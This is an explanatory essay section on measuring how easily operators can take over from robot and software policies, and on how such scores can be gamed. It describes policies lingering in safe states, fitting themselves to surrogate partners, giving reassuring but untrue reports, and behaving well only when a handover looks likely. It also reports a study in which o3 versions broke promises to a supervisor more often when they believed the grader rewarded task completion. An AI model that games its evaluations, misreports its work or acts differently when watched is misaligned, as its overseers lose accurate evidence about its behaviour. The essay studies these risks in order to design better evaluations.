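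Recovery RL also struggles where mistakes are permanent. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested it and other methods in simulations where the experimenter can adjust how easily a robot gets trapped. In one, a force pulls the robot into a sink that it is too weak to leave. As the sink grew, the methods that had to continue without resets ended more of their test runs inside it. When the sink stayed the same size but the force was weak enough for the robot to escape, none of them stayed trapped. The pattern was the same for a robot arm working near a table edge. The share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the goals moved closer to the edge, but was zero when a shelf within reach caught whatever fell.

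One of the methods that got trapped came from *Learning to Undo* (2025), which combines a learned estimate of reversibility with rollback to an earlier state. The method had cut catastrophic failures by over 99% in the paper's two test environments. Rollback was critical to that result, but a physical robot can't use it to undo a stripped screw.

A planning method called MoReFree eventually avoided getting stuck in the sink by crossing it at high speed. It got a perfect score for not being trapped, but an operator who took over halfway across and slowed down to look around would probably have been stuck permanently. Training a policy to avoid getting trapped therefore doesn't ensure that an operator can take over safely.

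Shaik and Venkataraman's test for traps could still save operators a lot of work. It saves the simulator's exact state, searches for a way back to a normal starting state, then restores the saved state so the run can continue. If a thorough search finds no way back, a person probably won't either, and the experimenter can give the state a low recovery value without asking anyone. If the search succeeds, a person still has to try the recovery. Learned shortcuts are less reliable. One kind detects events that make sense in only one direction of time, but an object lying on the floor looks the same forwards and backwards, whether or not the robot can reach it.

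### Raising the score without making takeover easier

A policy can game the score most easily by staying in safe states. In the drill example, choosing handovers by the clock and having the balancing policy linger over the bench raised its *M* from 67% to 77% with no change in its grip. At the extreme, a policy that never moves leaves the operator an untouched task, which she completes 80% of the time. Its score is 80*w*, which is higher than the balancing policy's 92 + 67*w* once *w* exceeds about 7. Time limits and handovers at fixed stages of the task would reduce the incentive to linger. But if handovers happen only between stages, the policy can avoid them by never quite finishing a stage. Jiao and colleagues expected that a language model would similarly write fewer sentence endings if handovers came there, so they switched after words, which a model can hardly avoid. A robot's movements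 have no such natural unit. The constraint is harder to game by lingering, because spending more time in a safe stage doesn't improve the worst one.

A policy can also adapt to the habits of the surrogate. If the surrogate always closes its fingers before moving, the policy may learn a grip that works only for someone who does the same. West and colleagues suggest training with a varied pool of partners and more often using those that expose failures. An experimenter could also keep one surrogate out of training for testing. Neither remedy works if all the surrogates share a mistake, such as reacting instantly. Updating the surrogate as people adapt, which Sha and colleagues propose, would keep it realistic. But West and colleagues warn that partners who learn together may develop signals that only they understand, so the updates should come from new recordings of people, not from the surrogate's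 practice with the policy.

Scoring legibility can encourage a policy to give reports that reassure operators without informing them. If the score rises when operators feel confident or answer quickly, "all four screws are tight" will do well whether or not it is true. This is a realistic worry for software agents, because Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists downplaying issues among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well. The remedy is to compare the operator's answers with the simulator's records and to include many runs in which something has gone wrong. A policy can still learn which questions to expect and report only on those. Outside a simulator, there may be no complete record to check the answers against.

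Finally, a policy may make takeover easy only when a handover seems likely. It could hold the drill firmly whenever the operator's foot is near the pedal and only balance it the rest of the time. Testing handovers at random times removes the most obvious cue, but test conditions can still differ from ordinary use in other ways, such as the lighting or the wording of the task.

### Learning what the grader wants

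Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that training can make language models favour whatever they believe earns a good score. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.

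The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Anyone who tested the late version only with a grader known to value honesty would have judged it more trustworthy than the early one. Similarly, a software agent might write frank handover notes when it expects someone to score them and leave out its failed attempts when it doesn't.

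The experiment is limited evidence about robots, because a policy that turns images into arm movements may have no concept of a grader. It could still learn that a firm grip is rewarded near the pedal, since that requires only a correlation in the training data.

### Should designers train on the measure?

The main argument for training on ease of takeover is that ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for leaving the task in a state that someone else can easily continue from. A designer who only evaluates policies can reject one for its balancing grip on the drill, but has no good alternative if every available policy uses that grip. The tandem experiments show that training with handovers can help where a simpler remedy, penalising divergence from the partner, reduces solo success too much.

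But a measure becomes weaker evidence once a policy has trained on it. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues the grader's approval will score well on evaluations regardless of how it would behave elsewhere, and that training against bad behaviour may change only what the model believes is rewarded. If a designer trains on recovery value and it rises, they can't tell from that number whether operators would find takeover easier or the policy has adapted to the surrogate.

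The disagreement depends on whether a separate test could still reveal that the policy had gamed its score. For a robot arm, it probably could, because a person either finishes the job or drops the drill, and the arm can do little to influence how that outcome is judged. It therefore seems reasonable to train such a policy on recovery by surrogates and keep takeovers by real people for evaluation. Jiao and colleagues partly separated training from testing by using a different handover schedule in the test, but the partner was the same in both. The argument for keeping some measures out of training, particularly those based on the policy's own reports, is stronger for a capable software agent that may recognise when it is being tested.

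Reserving a measure for evaluation is hard, because choosing between policies by their test results is also a form of training. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a policy, all with a true recovery value of 80%, and tests each with 50 human takeovers. The best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck, so publishing that score would overstate the version's recovery value by about 10 points. The team would need to test the chosen version again with new takeovers, preferably with operators who had not taken part before.

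Evaluation can also use several measures, whereas training needs a single number, or at least a rule for trading one goal against another. Zhou and colleagues found in their study of shared control that objective performance did not capture which arrangement users preferred, and that experienced operators needed to intervene less than newcomers. They recommend reporting performance, intervention, workload and preference side by side. This might reveal that a policy had gamed the recovery score, for example if operators finished the task but found it exhausting.
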